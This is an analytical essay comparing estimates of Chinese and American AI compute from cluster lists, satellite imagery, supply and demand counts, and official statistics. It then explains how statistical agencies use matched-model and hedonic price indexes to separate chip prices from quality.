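*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, lists AI clusters mentioned in public sources and the performance of each. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the listed clusters and China had about 15%.

The list is a small sample. *US vs China*, a website that reuses the data, puts its coverage at 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance. Low coverage alone would not distort the comparison, but unequal coverage would:

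reported ratio = true ratio × (share of American compute listed ÷ share of Chinese compute listed)

If the list captured 20% of American compute and 10% of Chinese compute, the true ratio would be 2.5 to one. If those shares were reversed, it would be ten to one. Chinese operators have reasons not to disclose clusters that contain restricted chips, which points to the lower ratio, but customs records point to the higher one. The list is therefore little help in estimating the national ratio, though it is still useful for seeing how large single clusters have become.

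Tao (2025) reports similar shares in *China's AI compute centers*, 70% for the United States and 15% for China, and credits them to Epoch AI. She also cites the research organization RAND for an American lead of up to tenfold in high-performance clusters. Both estimates can be right if China's compute is in smaller or slower clusters.

### Satellite images of one site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is the most detailed estimate of any Chinese facility, and reconstructs Huawei's Horinger data center building by building. Satellite images show when each building is complete and how much cooling equipment it has. Since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. One of the site's three zones lacks the cooling that AI hardware needs, so Epoch AI leaves it out of the estimate.

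Epoch AI then estimates when a building began operating. Satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so colored fringes around a fan indicate that it is spinning. Water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside also suggest that the building is in use. Finally, Epoch AI converts power into a number of chips, using company disclosures and the efficiency of the Ascend models available at the time. It assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, a rate reported for the surrounding district.

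| Date | Buildings running | H100e | Power for computers (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 1, 4 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 1, 4, 5 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 141,000 | 351 |

Building 5 accounts for half of the August figure. If the racks were full instead of 76% full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

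Power use is a poor way to estimate compute. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had over 15 million H100e in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Applying that average to Horinger's 170 megawatts would give about 250,000 H100e, three times too many. The ratio also changes as Huawei changes chips. Building 6, which Epoch AI expects to hold Ascend 950DT chips, would raise the site's power by 63% but its compute by only 36%.

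Estimates based on individual sites give a minimum for a country's compute, because they cover only the sites that someone has found. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100e inside China, about 22 times the capacity of the Horinger site.

### ChinaTalk's count of supply

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip available to Chinese firms by any route, in four parts.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
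|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the estimate because the sellers are public companies. China legally bought about 2 million chips, of which 1.5 million were H20s, but the H20s account for less than half of the combined capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e).

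Huawei accounts for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Chinese firms made. Nine smaller makers supply the rest, led by Alibaba's T-Head, whose 470,000 chips equal only 70,500 H100e. Epoch AI's sales data cover only one of the nine, Cambricon, and so leave out about 160,000 H100e from the other eight. The range for Chinese-made compute is wide mainly because the conversion factors for Huawei's chips are doubtful.

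ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is wider than it should be because it adds up the four low ends and the four high ends. Those sums would give a 90% range only if all four errors always went in the same direction, so that a year of heavy smuggling was also a year in which Huawei made more chips than estimated. If the errors were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The correct range is probably between these two, because a tighter export rule can push buyers toward both smuggling and renting.

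### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling combines a CNAS estimate that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 with a simulation for 2025. The simulation draws each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia servers made by the American firm Supermicro.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, the Supermicro scheme and that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never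 have arrived, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

The detection rate has the largest effect on the estimate. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found about a quarter of the traffic, with a range of 10% to 80%. Detecting 300,000 H100e would imply a total of 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%.

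On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it uses 38 to 150 vendors and about 200 to 12,000 chips each. Typical values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give about 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for chips that buyers brought in without going through the market.

The export-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e through 2025, and the market-side estimate has a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI combines them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either estimate's own range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Both estimates use several of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

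Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 47% above ChinaTalk's because it includes both more chips and more computing power per chip. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, 23% more than the 378,000 in its tally of the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. It also puts the average chip at 1.42 H100e, compared with 1.20, because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

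Using Epoch AI's median instead would raise ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million. The world total would not change, because Nvidia had already recorded the additional chips as sales to other buyers.

### Compute rented abroad

The largest of the four parts of ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese firms' use of foreign data centers, also has the least evidence. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each foreign data center that Chinese firms are reported to use, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements. The largest of these data centers is a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

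Individual deals are easier to document. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion contract that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e. Reaching ChinaTalk's median would take 27 such deals. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

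King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents at most about 9 million H100e. She starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, removing what American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller owners leaves about 9 million that someone could rent. Her lower bound, from reported deals, is 670,000 H100e, and she thinks the actual number is probably near it. The 670,000 is separate from Epoch AI's similar figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e.

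The upper bound is not very useful as an estimate because it assumes that Chinese firms rent every available chip. There is no good evidence for choosing between 670,000 and ChinaTalk's 1,026,000.

### Working backward from demand

A day after the supply count, ChinaTalk published a demand-side estimate by a different writer, Nick Corvino, who did not see the first until he had finished. He estimated how many chips Chinese AI systems need for the work they do.

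Corvino estimates that running models for users takes 237,000 H100e operating continuously. Casual users need only about 1,000 of these, even with 300 million people asking a few short questions a day. Business customers need about 50,000, since he assumes Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. He is least sure of the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

For training, he starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raises that by half for suspected under-reporting and extends it to 20 other developers and organizations of various sizes, with allowances for failed runs and experiments. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months of the year at 80% of capacity supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.

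The rest is arithmetic:

- 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000, since chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time.
- 431,000 + 128,000 = about 558,000, the smallest fleet that could do the work.
- 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million, if only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment.

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and common opinion. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. If the 55% also varies within Corvino's own range of 40 to 70%, the answer ranges from 1.6 to 7.2 million, not counting uncertainty about the workloads.

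The close agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is mostly luck and gives no reason to narrow either range. Even if both were unbiased, errors as large as their stated ranges suggest would put them within 5% of each other less than one time in ten. The demand estimate does make a total of half a million, or of 20 million, look unlikely. ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude, and its *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the total as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

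A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article raises a harder problem. China's State Council Information Office says the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. Corvino assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour, so that volume would require 7.3 million H100e running around the clock, thirty times his figure for all such work. The official count probably includes a great deal of input text and many small models, which chips process much faster than he assumes. Still, if his assumptions can be that far from the official statistics, the 2.8 million figure is a rough consistency check at best.

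### Why the estimates differ

| Method | Date | Boundary | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ÷ price | End of 2025 | Owned by the country's firms, without smuggled chips | 8-bit speed | China just over 5% |
| Customs records | 2022 to 2026 | Located in the country | 8-bit speed | US 72%, China about 10% |
| Known clusters | Early 2025 | Located in the country | 16-bit speed | US 75%, China 15% |
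| Count of supply | Early 2026 | Available to the country's firms anywhere | 8-bit speed | China 2.8 million H100e |
| Demand | Early 2026 | Needed by the country's firms | H100e of work | China 2.8 million H100e |
| Official statistics | End of 2025 | Located in the country | 16-bit exaflops | China 1,590 exaflops, or 1.6 million H100e |
| Satellite images | August 2026 | One site | 8-bit speed | Horinger, 81,000 H100e |

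The largest differences come from what each estimate counts. Without rented compute, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's 20 million, which is close to the customs estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 1.9 million. It says that 300,000 H100e would be a quarter of what China imported legally or made, which implies about 1.2 million, and smuggled chips add 660,000. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI totals agree partly because ChinaTalk took its Huawei and Nvidia quantities from Epoch AI.

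To see the effect on the ratio, suppose the United States had 75% of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Chinese firms rented all their foreign compute from American owners.

| What counts as China's | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 15 | 1.2 | 12 to 1 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 15 | 1.9 | 8 to 1 |
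| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 14 | 2.9 | 5 to 1 |

Coverage matters most for the cluster list and for China's official statistics. Tao cites an IDC projection of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, while the government later reported 1,590. Both figures use FP16, but the government's is about 50% higher, presumably because it includes more machines or because more came online than IDC expected.

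Estimates from different dates are hard to compare because the totals grow so fast. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3 times a year, or about 10% a month, dividing a current Chinese total by a six-month-old world total would overstate China's share by about 80%. ChinaTalk's Chinese total of 2.8 million H100e is 19% of the 15 million reported for the world in January 2026, but 14% of the 20 million in use by April.

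Differences in how chips are weighted explain little of the disagreement, because nearly all of these estimates weight chips by peak 8-bit or 16-bit speed. The estimates could still share an error. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at serving models, and counting each H20 as one H100 would add about 1.3 million H100e to China's total.

These distinctions help explain why commentators quote different ratios. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, which matches the customs shares. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine to one, close to the ratio for chips that each country's firms hold. King expects Chinese firms to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to one. That projection excludes rented chips.

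Forecasts of new compute vary even more because they depend on export policy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if the US government banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If the government instead allowed exports of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. The US rule of January 2026, which allows case-by-case sales of chips such as the H200, matches neither scenario.

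## How do statistical agencies separate price from quality?

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by price. Statistical agencies do something similar for whole economies. Spending on a product equals its price times the quantity sold, so the growth in quantity follows from the growth in the other two:

quantity index = spending index ÷ price index

Economists use deflation to turn a spending index into a quantity index by dividing it by a price index. Each index is the ratio of one period's figure to an earlier period's. National accountants depend on deflation because most of their data record spending. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Estimating Methods* (2023), most components of the American national accounts start from figures that already combine price and quantity.

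Measured quantity depends on what the price index holds constant. Suppose a country doubles its spending on computers, and the typical computer is twice as good at the same price. Dividing spending by the price of a typical computer gives twice the quantity, because this counts only the number of computers. But the price of a given amount of quality has halved, so dividing by that price gives four times the quantity. Agencies aim for the second measure, and the hard part is finding out how much better the new computers are.

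### Average prices

The simplest price index is the change in the average selling price, which economists call a unit value index. Companies such as Walmart and Amazon report average prices to their investors. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index*, point out that the index is reliable only when all the goods are identical. When goods differ, the average also changes with the mix of goods sold. If everyone buys a $500 notebook computer and then half of the buyers switch to a $1,000 model, the average price rises by 50%, though neither model has become more expensive.

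Haltiwanger and colleagues measured this effect with sales records for notebooks from thousands of shops and online retailers between 2017 and 2020. The average price rose about 2.0% a year, even though models that stayed on sale were getting cheaper. Their falling prices lowered the average by 6.3 percentage points a year, but buyers were moving to better notebooks, and changes in which models people bought raised it by 8.3 points.

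Average chip prices are not useful deflators for measuring compute, because dividing a country's chip spending by the average price only gives the number of chips it bought.

### Matched models

A matched-model index follows only products that are on sale, unchanged, in both periods. The agency divides each product's new price by its old price and averages the ratios, usually giving more weight to products that sell more. Switching to a more expensive model does not change the ratios. For the notebooks, a matched-model index fell 6.6% a year while the average price rose.

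The method picks up improvements only through the prices of older products. Suppose a chipmaker launches a chip for $300 that is twice as fast as its existing $300 chip. If it cuts the old chip's price to $150, the index correctly falls by half, but if it keeps the price at $300 until the old chip is withdrawn, the index does not change.

For much of the 2010s, Intel kept a chip's price fixed and then replaced it with a better one at a similar price. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of the i3-2100 processor, which cost $120 from its launch in early 2011 until Intel discontinued it two years later. Its replacement, the i3-3210, was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117. A strict matched-model index records no price change for either chip.

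Matched models also miss the savings when a buyer switches to a seller that charges less for the same quality, because they track each seller's price separately. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017) found such price differences in contract chip manufacturing, where factories make chips that other companies design, and showed that a standard index overstates price growth there.

### Producers' reported costs

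When a product changes, an agency can ask the producer what the change cost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) illustrates this with nails. A maker of steel nails starts galvanizing them against rust and raises the price from $1.25 to $2.00. Galvanizing adds $0.50 to the cost of production, so the Bureau subtracts $0.50 from the new price:

(2.00 − 0.50) ÷ 1.25 = 1.20

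The price of a nail of constant quality therefore rose 20%, though the price on the invoice rose 60%.

Producers' cost estimates work for nails but poorly for computers. A $1,200 desktop computer might have come with 1 gigabyte of memory in 2004 and 8 in 2010, along with a hard drive more than ten times as large, and the Bureau doubted that cost estimates could keep up with such changes. Chips pose a deeper problem because a newer manufacturing process can make them both faster and cheaper to produce, so the cost of the improvement may be zero or negative even though buyers gain a lot. Some producers also can't or won't give a cost figure, in which case the Bureau normally assumes that the product's price moved like the average of the others in the same index.

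### Hedonic regression

A hedonic regression estimates the value of each characteristic from market prices. The Bureau collected the prices and specifications of 2,022 desktop computer configurations from manufacturers' websites and regressed price on the specifications. Each extra gigabyte of memory was associated with a $25.77 higher price, other things equal. So if a producer raises the memory of a $1,000 computer from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes and keeps the price the same, the improvement is worth 1.5 × $25.77, or about $38.66, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 3.9%.

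Regression coefficients measure what buyers pay, which is not always the same as what a machine can do. In the Bureau's desktop model, one company's computers sold for $805 less than others with the same listed features. The Bureau attributes such gaps to factors such as name recognition, customer loyalty and better marketing.

The time-dummy method goes a step further and gets the price index directly from the regression. It uses data from two periods at once:

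ln p = a + Σ b x + d D + e

- ln p is the natural logarithm of a product's price.
- a is a constant.
- Each x is a characteristic, often a logarithm too, such as the log of the number of processor cores. The b in front of it is the effect of that characteristic on the log price, and Σ means that these effects are added up over all the characteristics.
- D, the time dummy, is 0 for prices in the first period and 1 for prices in the second.
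- d is the change in the log price between the periods for a product whose characteristics stay the same.
- e is the residual, the part of the log price that the rest of the equation fails to explain.

To turn d into a price change, the analyst raises the number 2.718 to the power d, written exp(d), and subtracts 1. If d is −0.05, exp(d) is 0.951, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 4.9%. If d is zero, the quality-adjusted price has not changed.

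The equation gives each characteristic one value for both periods, even if the market has started to value memory more and clock speed less. Pooling many years into one regression provides more data but makes this assumption harder to defend, so analysts often estimate the equation for two neighboring periods at a time. The alternative is hedonic imputation, which uses a separate regression for each period:

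first period: ln p = a₁ + Σ b₁ x + e

second period: ln p = a₂ + Σ b₂ x + e

The analyst uses both regressions to predict what every product would have cost in each period, including products sold in only one period. The price index is the exponential of the average difference between the second-period and first-period predicted log prices. The value of a characteristic can now change between periods, but each regression has only about half the data.

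Haltiwanger and colleagues used a hedonic method to convert each notebook into units of constant quality, based on characteristics such as memory, storage, screen size and battery life. They then divided total spending by the total number of units. The resulting price fell about 11.0% a year while the average notebook price rose 2.0%, so the quality of the average notebook must have grown about 13% a year. The equivalent for AI chips would be the price per H100e, with chips weighted by market prices instead of peak speed.

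Hedonic studies of computers have produced fairly similar results. The Bureau cites three studies of mainframes, covering various periods between 1951 and 1984, and one of personal computers. All four found that quality-adjusted prices fell between 21% and 28% a year. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) get better indexes in *Quality Adjustment at Scale* by combining hedonic regressions with records of the price and sales of each item. Nobody publishes records that detailed for AI chips.

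### From prices to a quantity index

Suppose a country buys 1,000 chips a year, and all the models change between the first year and the second. Speed is relative to chip A.

| Year | Chip | Speed | Price | Number bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | $10,000 | 600 | $6.0 million |
| 1 | B | 2 | $16,000 | 400 | $6.4 million |
| 2 | C | 2 | $12,000 | 500 | $6.0 million |
| 2 | D | 4 | $19,200 | 500 | $9.6 million |

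The average price rises from $12,400 to $15,600, or 26%. Spending rises by the same 26%, so deflating by the average price gives no growth in quantity. A matched-model index is impossible because no chip is on sale in both years.

A time-dummy regression with speed as the only characteristic fits these invented prices exactly:

ln p = 9.21 + 0.678 × ln(speed) − 0.288 × D

The 0.678 means that a chip twice as fast costs 1.6 times as much. The −0.288 gives a price index of exp(−0.288) = 0.75, so the price of a chip of given speed fell 25%. The rest is division:

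- spending index = 15.6 ÷ 12.4 = 1.26
- quantity index = 1.26 ÷ 0.75 = 1.68

The country bought 68% more computing capacity, as buyers value it, with the same number of chips.

Imputation gives the same answer here. The first year's regression predicts that D would have cost $25,600 in year 1, and the second year's regression predicts that A would have cost $7,500 in year 2. All four chips show a 25% fall in price. If D had instead sold for $21,600, the predicted price of a chip like A would have fallen 33%, and the predicted price of a chip like D only 16%. The average would still be 25%, but a country that mostly buys slow chips would have gained more than one that buys fast ones, and a single time-dummy coefficient would not show this difference.

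Statisticians can also skip the price index and multiply the actual quantities by prices from a reference year, a method BEA's *Glossary* calls direct valuation. BEA uses it for military aircraft, among other things. At the regression's predicted year-1 prices, the second year's chips are worth 500 × $16,000 + 500 × $25,600 = $20.8 million, which is 1.68 times the first year's $12.4 million.

An H100e total resembles direct valuation because it multiplies each chip count by a fixed weight, but that weight is the chip's speed rather than its price in a reference year. Measured by speed, this country's purchases grew 114%, from 1,400 to 3,000 units, compared with 68% measured by price. The gap arises because the H100e formula counts a chip that is twice as fast as two chips, while buyers in this example pay only 1.6 times as much for it.

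### Choosing between methods with few products

Real data never fit this neatly, and agencies often have few products to work with. Adams and Sawyer tested hedonic methods under these conditions, using Intel's list prices for orders of 1,000 chips. Their main case is the change from the third to the fourth quarter of 2017, when Intel withdrew 13 models, introduced 12 and kept the prices of the other 79 the same. The matched-model index shows no change, while the four hedonic versions they tried show prices falling by between 1.7% and 2.1%.

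They then generated an artificial market 1,000 times as large as the real one, with the same averages and correlations, and repeatedly drew samples of the original size from it. For each sample, they compared the four indexes with the values for the whole artificial market. The simple time-dummy index typically missed by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points and the others by 1.4 to 1.6. The time-dummy index came closest even when the target value came from one of the other methods. More flexible methods may be less biased, but with so few chips their extra noise outweighs any reduction in bias. A version that allowed for special pricing of new and departing chips did better only with samples above about 500 observations.

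Even the best method was off by more than half of the price change it was meant to measure. In another pair of quarters, from 2014, prices fell so little that recording no change was usually more accurate than any hedonic estimate. These results are a reason for caution with AI chips, because far fewer than 90 models are on sale at any time.

Errors can also build up over time. Agencies usually estimate changes over one short period at a time and multiply the results together, a method called chaining. An error of half a percentage point in the same direction every quarter adds up to about 10% in five years. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2026), in *When Do Chained Deflators for IT Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, compared chained indexes with an index that estimates all periods together. The chained indexes overstated quality growth in 9 of the 12 categories of IT goods studied.

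### Microprocessors in the US producer price index

In 1987, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began researching hedonic models of computers for its producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive. It used the models to adjust individual prices, as in the memory example, and took some of its early data from advertisements in *Computer Shopper* magazine. The consumer price index also used hedonic regressions for personal computers from January 1998 to September 2003, according to the Bureau's *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment*. For microprocessors, the main processors in ordinary computers, the Bureau kept to matched models, although *An Alternative Methodology* (Holdway 2001), by a member of its staff, had proposed a different way to value their quality.

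Matched models seemed to work well at first. The microprocessor index fell about 38% a year between 2000 and 2009, because Intel cut the prices of its older chips whenever it launched better ones. From 2010 to 2014 the index fell only about 4% a year. If spending on microprocessors is flat, deflating it by an index that falls 38% a year implies that quantity grows about 60% a year, compared with about 4% for an index that falls 4% a year.

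Intel had changed its pricing. According to earlier research cited by Adams and Sawyer, every microprocessor Intel launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price change within four quarters, but only 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2013 did. Progress probably slowed too, since smaller transistors no longer brought the same gains in speed and cost. Still, among Intel chips priced between $200 and $299, the average score on PassMark, a test of processor performance, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11% a year. That suggests the price of a given amount of performance was falling faster than the official 4%, but much more slowly than 38%.

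Bureau analysts recalculated the index with hedonic adjustments for desktop chips. From January 2009 to March 2015, the official index fell 31% and the hedonic versions fell about 39%. Hedonic methods therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown in the index's decline, at least with the characteristics the analysts chose. Other choices give much steeper falls, and economists have argued over which are right. The analysts expected a larger gap if they had also adjusted notebook and server chips.

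In January 2018 the Bureau adopted a time-dummy regression for desktop microprocessors, estimated on two neighboring quarters and repeated every quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) lists the characteristics that the regression can include:

- cores, the separate processing units on the chip
- threads, the number of instruction streams it can handle at once
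- base frequency and turbo frequency, its normal and maximum clock speeds
- cache, its fast on-chip memory, divided by the number of cores
- thermal design power, roughly the heat it gives off under a heavy load
- integrated graphics

The regression always includes the PassMark score as well, because benchmarks can capture improvements that the other characteristics miss. Each quarter, a statistical procedure picks the remaining characteristics by testing which combination best predicts the prices of chips left out of the regression.

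The first regression used only PassMark, cores and threads, and gave a d of about 0.007, or a price rise of 0.71%. With 81 observations the standard error was about 0.06, so the data were consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 13% rise, and one quarter's result is very weak evidence of how prices changed.

*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors* (2018) describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics extended the method to data center processors that July. The server regression leaves out integrated graphics, replaces the PassMark benchmark with SPEC, which is common for servers, and adds squared terms for some characteristics. The first result was a price change of exactly zero. A time-dummy regression gives that result if the same chips are on sale at the same prices in both quarters, which is presumably what happened. The Bureau later added notebook processors.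 According to Adams and Sawyer, it also drops chips more than 15 months old.

In January 2024 the Bureau corrected a flaw in the step from logarithms back to prices. Suppose the regression predicts $100 for each of two chips. In the first quarter they sell for $80 and $125, and in the second for $90 and $111. The average log price is almost the same in both quarters, so d is about zero, but the average price in dollars has fallen about 2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) gives the correction:

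price change = exp(d) × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

Here τ₁ is the average of exp(e) over the first quarter's products, where e is the regression residual, and τ₂ is the same average for the second quarter. In the example, τ₁ is 1.025 and τ₂ is 1.005, so τ₂/τ₁ is about 0.98, which gives the missing 2% fall.

Adams and Sawyer's paper prints the formula with τ₂ ÷ τ₁ added, where the Bureau multiplies by it. The printed version can't be right, since it would turn unchanged prices into a 100% rise, and their results show that they didn't use it. For late 2017, their regression has a d of −0.026, a fall of 2.6%, but their reported index fell 1.7%. The τ₂ ÷ τ₁ correction seems to account for the difference, which is large enough to matter.

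### Agencies in other countries

Statistical agencies in Britain, Germany and Japan have also used hedonic regressions for computers. EU governments' 1997 pact on growth and budgets made it more important for their national growth figures to be comparable. Eurostat's *Handbook on Price and Volume Measures in National Accounts* sets out common methods for deflation, covering both general principles and individual goods and services. Researchers continue to test alternatives. *Scanner Data, Product Churn and Quality Adjustment* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2026) compared several hedonic and conventional indexes on two years of Japanese laptop sales.

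Using the same method across countries matters because the choice of price index can outweigh real differences between them. If two countries each made the purchases in the example above, but one deflated its spending by average prices and the other by the hedonic index, the first would report no growth in quantity and the second would report 68% growth.

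## How much does a hedonic index depend on the characteristics chosen?

Estimates of how fast the prices of Intel's desktop processors fell between 2009 and 2013 range from 9% to 45% a year, although economists used the same time-dummy method on much the same chips. The regressions differ mainly in the characteristics they include. If spending on the chips had stayed flat, the quality-adjusted quantity bought would have grown by almost half over the four years at the 9% rate and elevenfold at the 45% rate.

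### The case for a single benchmark

In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) explained chip prices with one characteristic, the chip's score on the SPEC benchmark, which times a chip on real tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and modeling the weather. They used the "speed" score, which measures how fast the chip finishes one task, rather than the "rate" score, which measures how much work it gets through when running many tasks at once. For comparison, they also ran the regression on seven technical characteristics, including clock speed, number of cores and cache size. They ran each version on all of Intel's list prices, and again on only the prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale.

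| Price change a year, 2009 to 2013 | First four quarters' prices | All prices |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | −42% | −27% |
| Seven technical characteristics | −14% | −12% |

The official index fell about 6% a year. Byrne and colleagues prefer the benchmark-based figure of 42%, arguing that a benchmark measures what the user gets from a chip, while technical characteristics measure what the maker put into it. Clock speed was a good guide to performance until about 2004, when heat stopped it from rising. Intel then added cores and improved their design, and the average SPEC rate score of its new chips kept rising by about 29% a year. The regression on technical characteristics implies that chip quality didn't improve at all between 2010 and 2013, which is hard to believe.

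They also point out that the average list price of newly launched chips with SPEC scores fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013 while the chips got better, so the quality-adjusted price must have fallen faster. These chips were about half of the models and mostly the more expensive ones. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while that of chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

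The regression is restricted to early prices because Intel tended to leave list prices unchanged. Large buyers may have received unlisted discounts on older chips, or the list prices may have been accurate but few people bought the older chips. In both cases, a regression that weights all list prices equally makes prices look too stable.

Sawyer and So (2017), in *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, object that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to cover everything a company sells, and that a new chip's shipments rise for several months before they peak. They cite research that found the relationship between Intel's list prices and retail prices did not change after 2006. That is weak evidence against hidden discounts, because retail accounts for only about a fifth of Intel's volume and the discounts would have gone to large computer makers.

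### Adding more characteristics

In a draft written at the Bureau, Sawyer and So rebuilt the single-benchmark regression from Intel's public price lists and then changed the characteristics. The table gives the results for 2009 to 2013 from the final version, published the next year, and the share of the variation in log prices that each regression explains.

| Regression or index | Price change a year | Variation explained | Growth in quantity over four years, if spending were flat |
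|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score only | −45% | 65% | 11-fold |
| SPEC rate score only | −30% | 84% | 4.1-fold |
| Average of all 512 specifications | −14% | | 1.9-fold |
| Both scores and seven characteristics | −9% | 96% | 1.4-fold |
| Official index | −6.6% | | 1.3-fold |

The speed score misses a lot of what Intel charges for. Three Intel chips, the i3-6100, i7-4790K and i7-5960X, have nearly the same speed scores (73, 71 and 72), but they have two, four and eight cores, rate scores of 132, 183 and 328, and prices of $117, $339 and $999. Byrne and colleagues say the rate score gave them very similar results, but they did not publish them. The Bureau's published regressions show a gap of 15 percentage points, so for now they are the better evidence.

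The reason for the gap lies in how the time dummy works. When a regression has one characteristic, the score s, its time-dummy coefficient d always satisfies

d = (change in average ln p) − b × (change in average ln s)

Here b is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the price rises when the score rises by 1%. A higher b treats the same improvement in score as a larger gain in quality, so prices seem to fall faster. Byrne and colleagues' elasticities for 2009 to 2013 are between 2.6 and 2.9, so a chip with twice the speed score costs six or seven times as much. With the rate score, the Bureau's elasticities are between 1.5 and 1.7, so a chip with twice the score costs about three times as much.

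For example, Intel's chips in the $200 to $299 range gained 11% a year on the PassMark test. If their prices stayed the same, their quality-adjusted price fell 10% a year with an elasticity of price with respect to performance of 1, 15% with 1.6 and 24% with 2.6.

An elasticity of 2.6 probably includes the value of things other than speed. Within a generation, Intel's faster chips usually had more cores and more cache too, and buyers paid for those as well. If speed is the only characteristic in the regression, its coefficient includes the value of the extra cores and cache. The regression then values later chips that have faster cores, but no more of them, as if they had extra cores. The choice of characteristics matters most for the change from 2010 to 2011. In the Bureau's regressions, prices fell 66% that year with the speed score, 51% with the rate score and 10% with all nine regressors.

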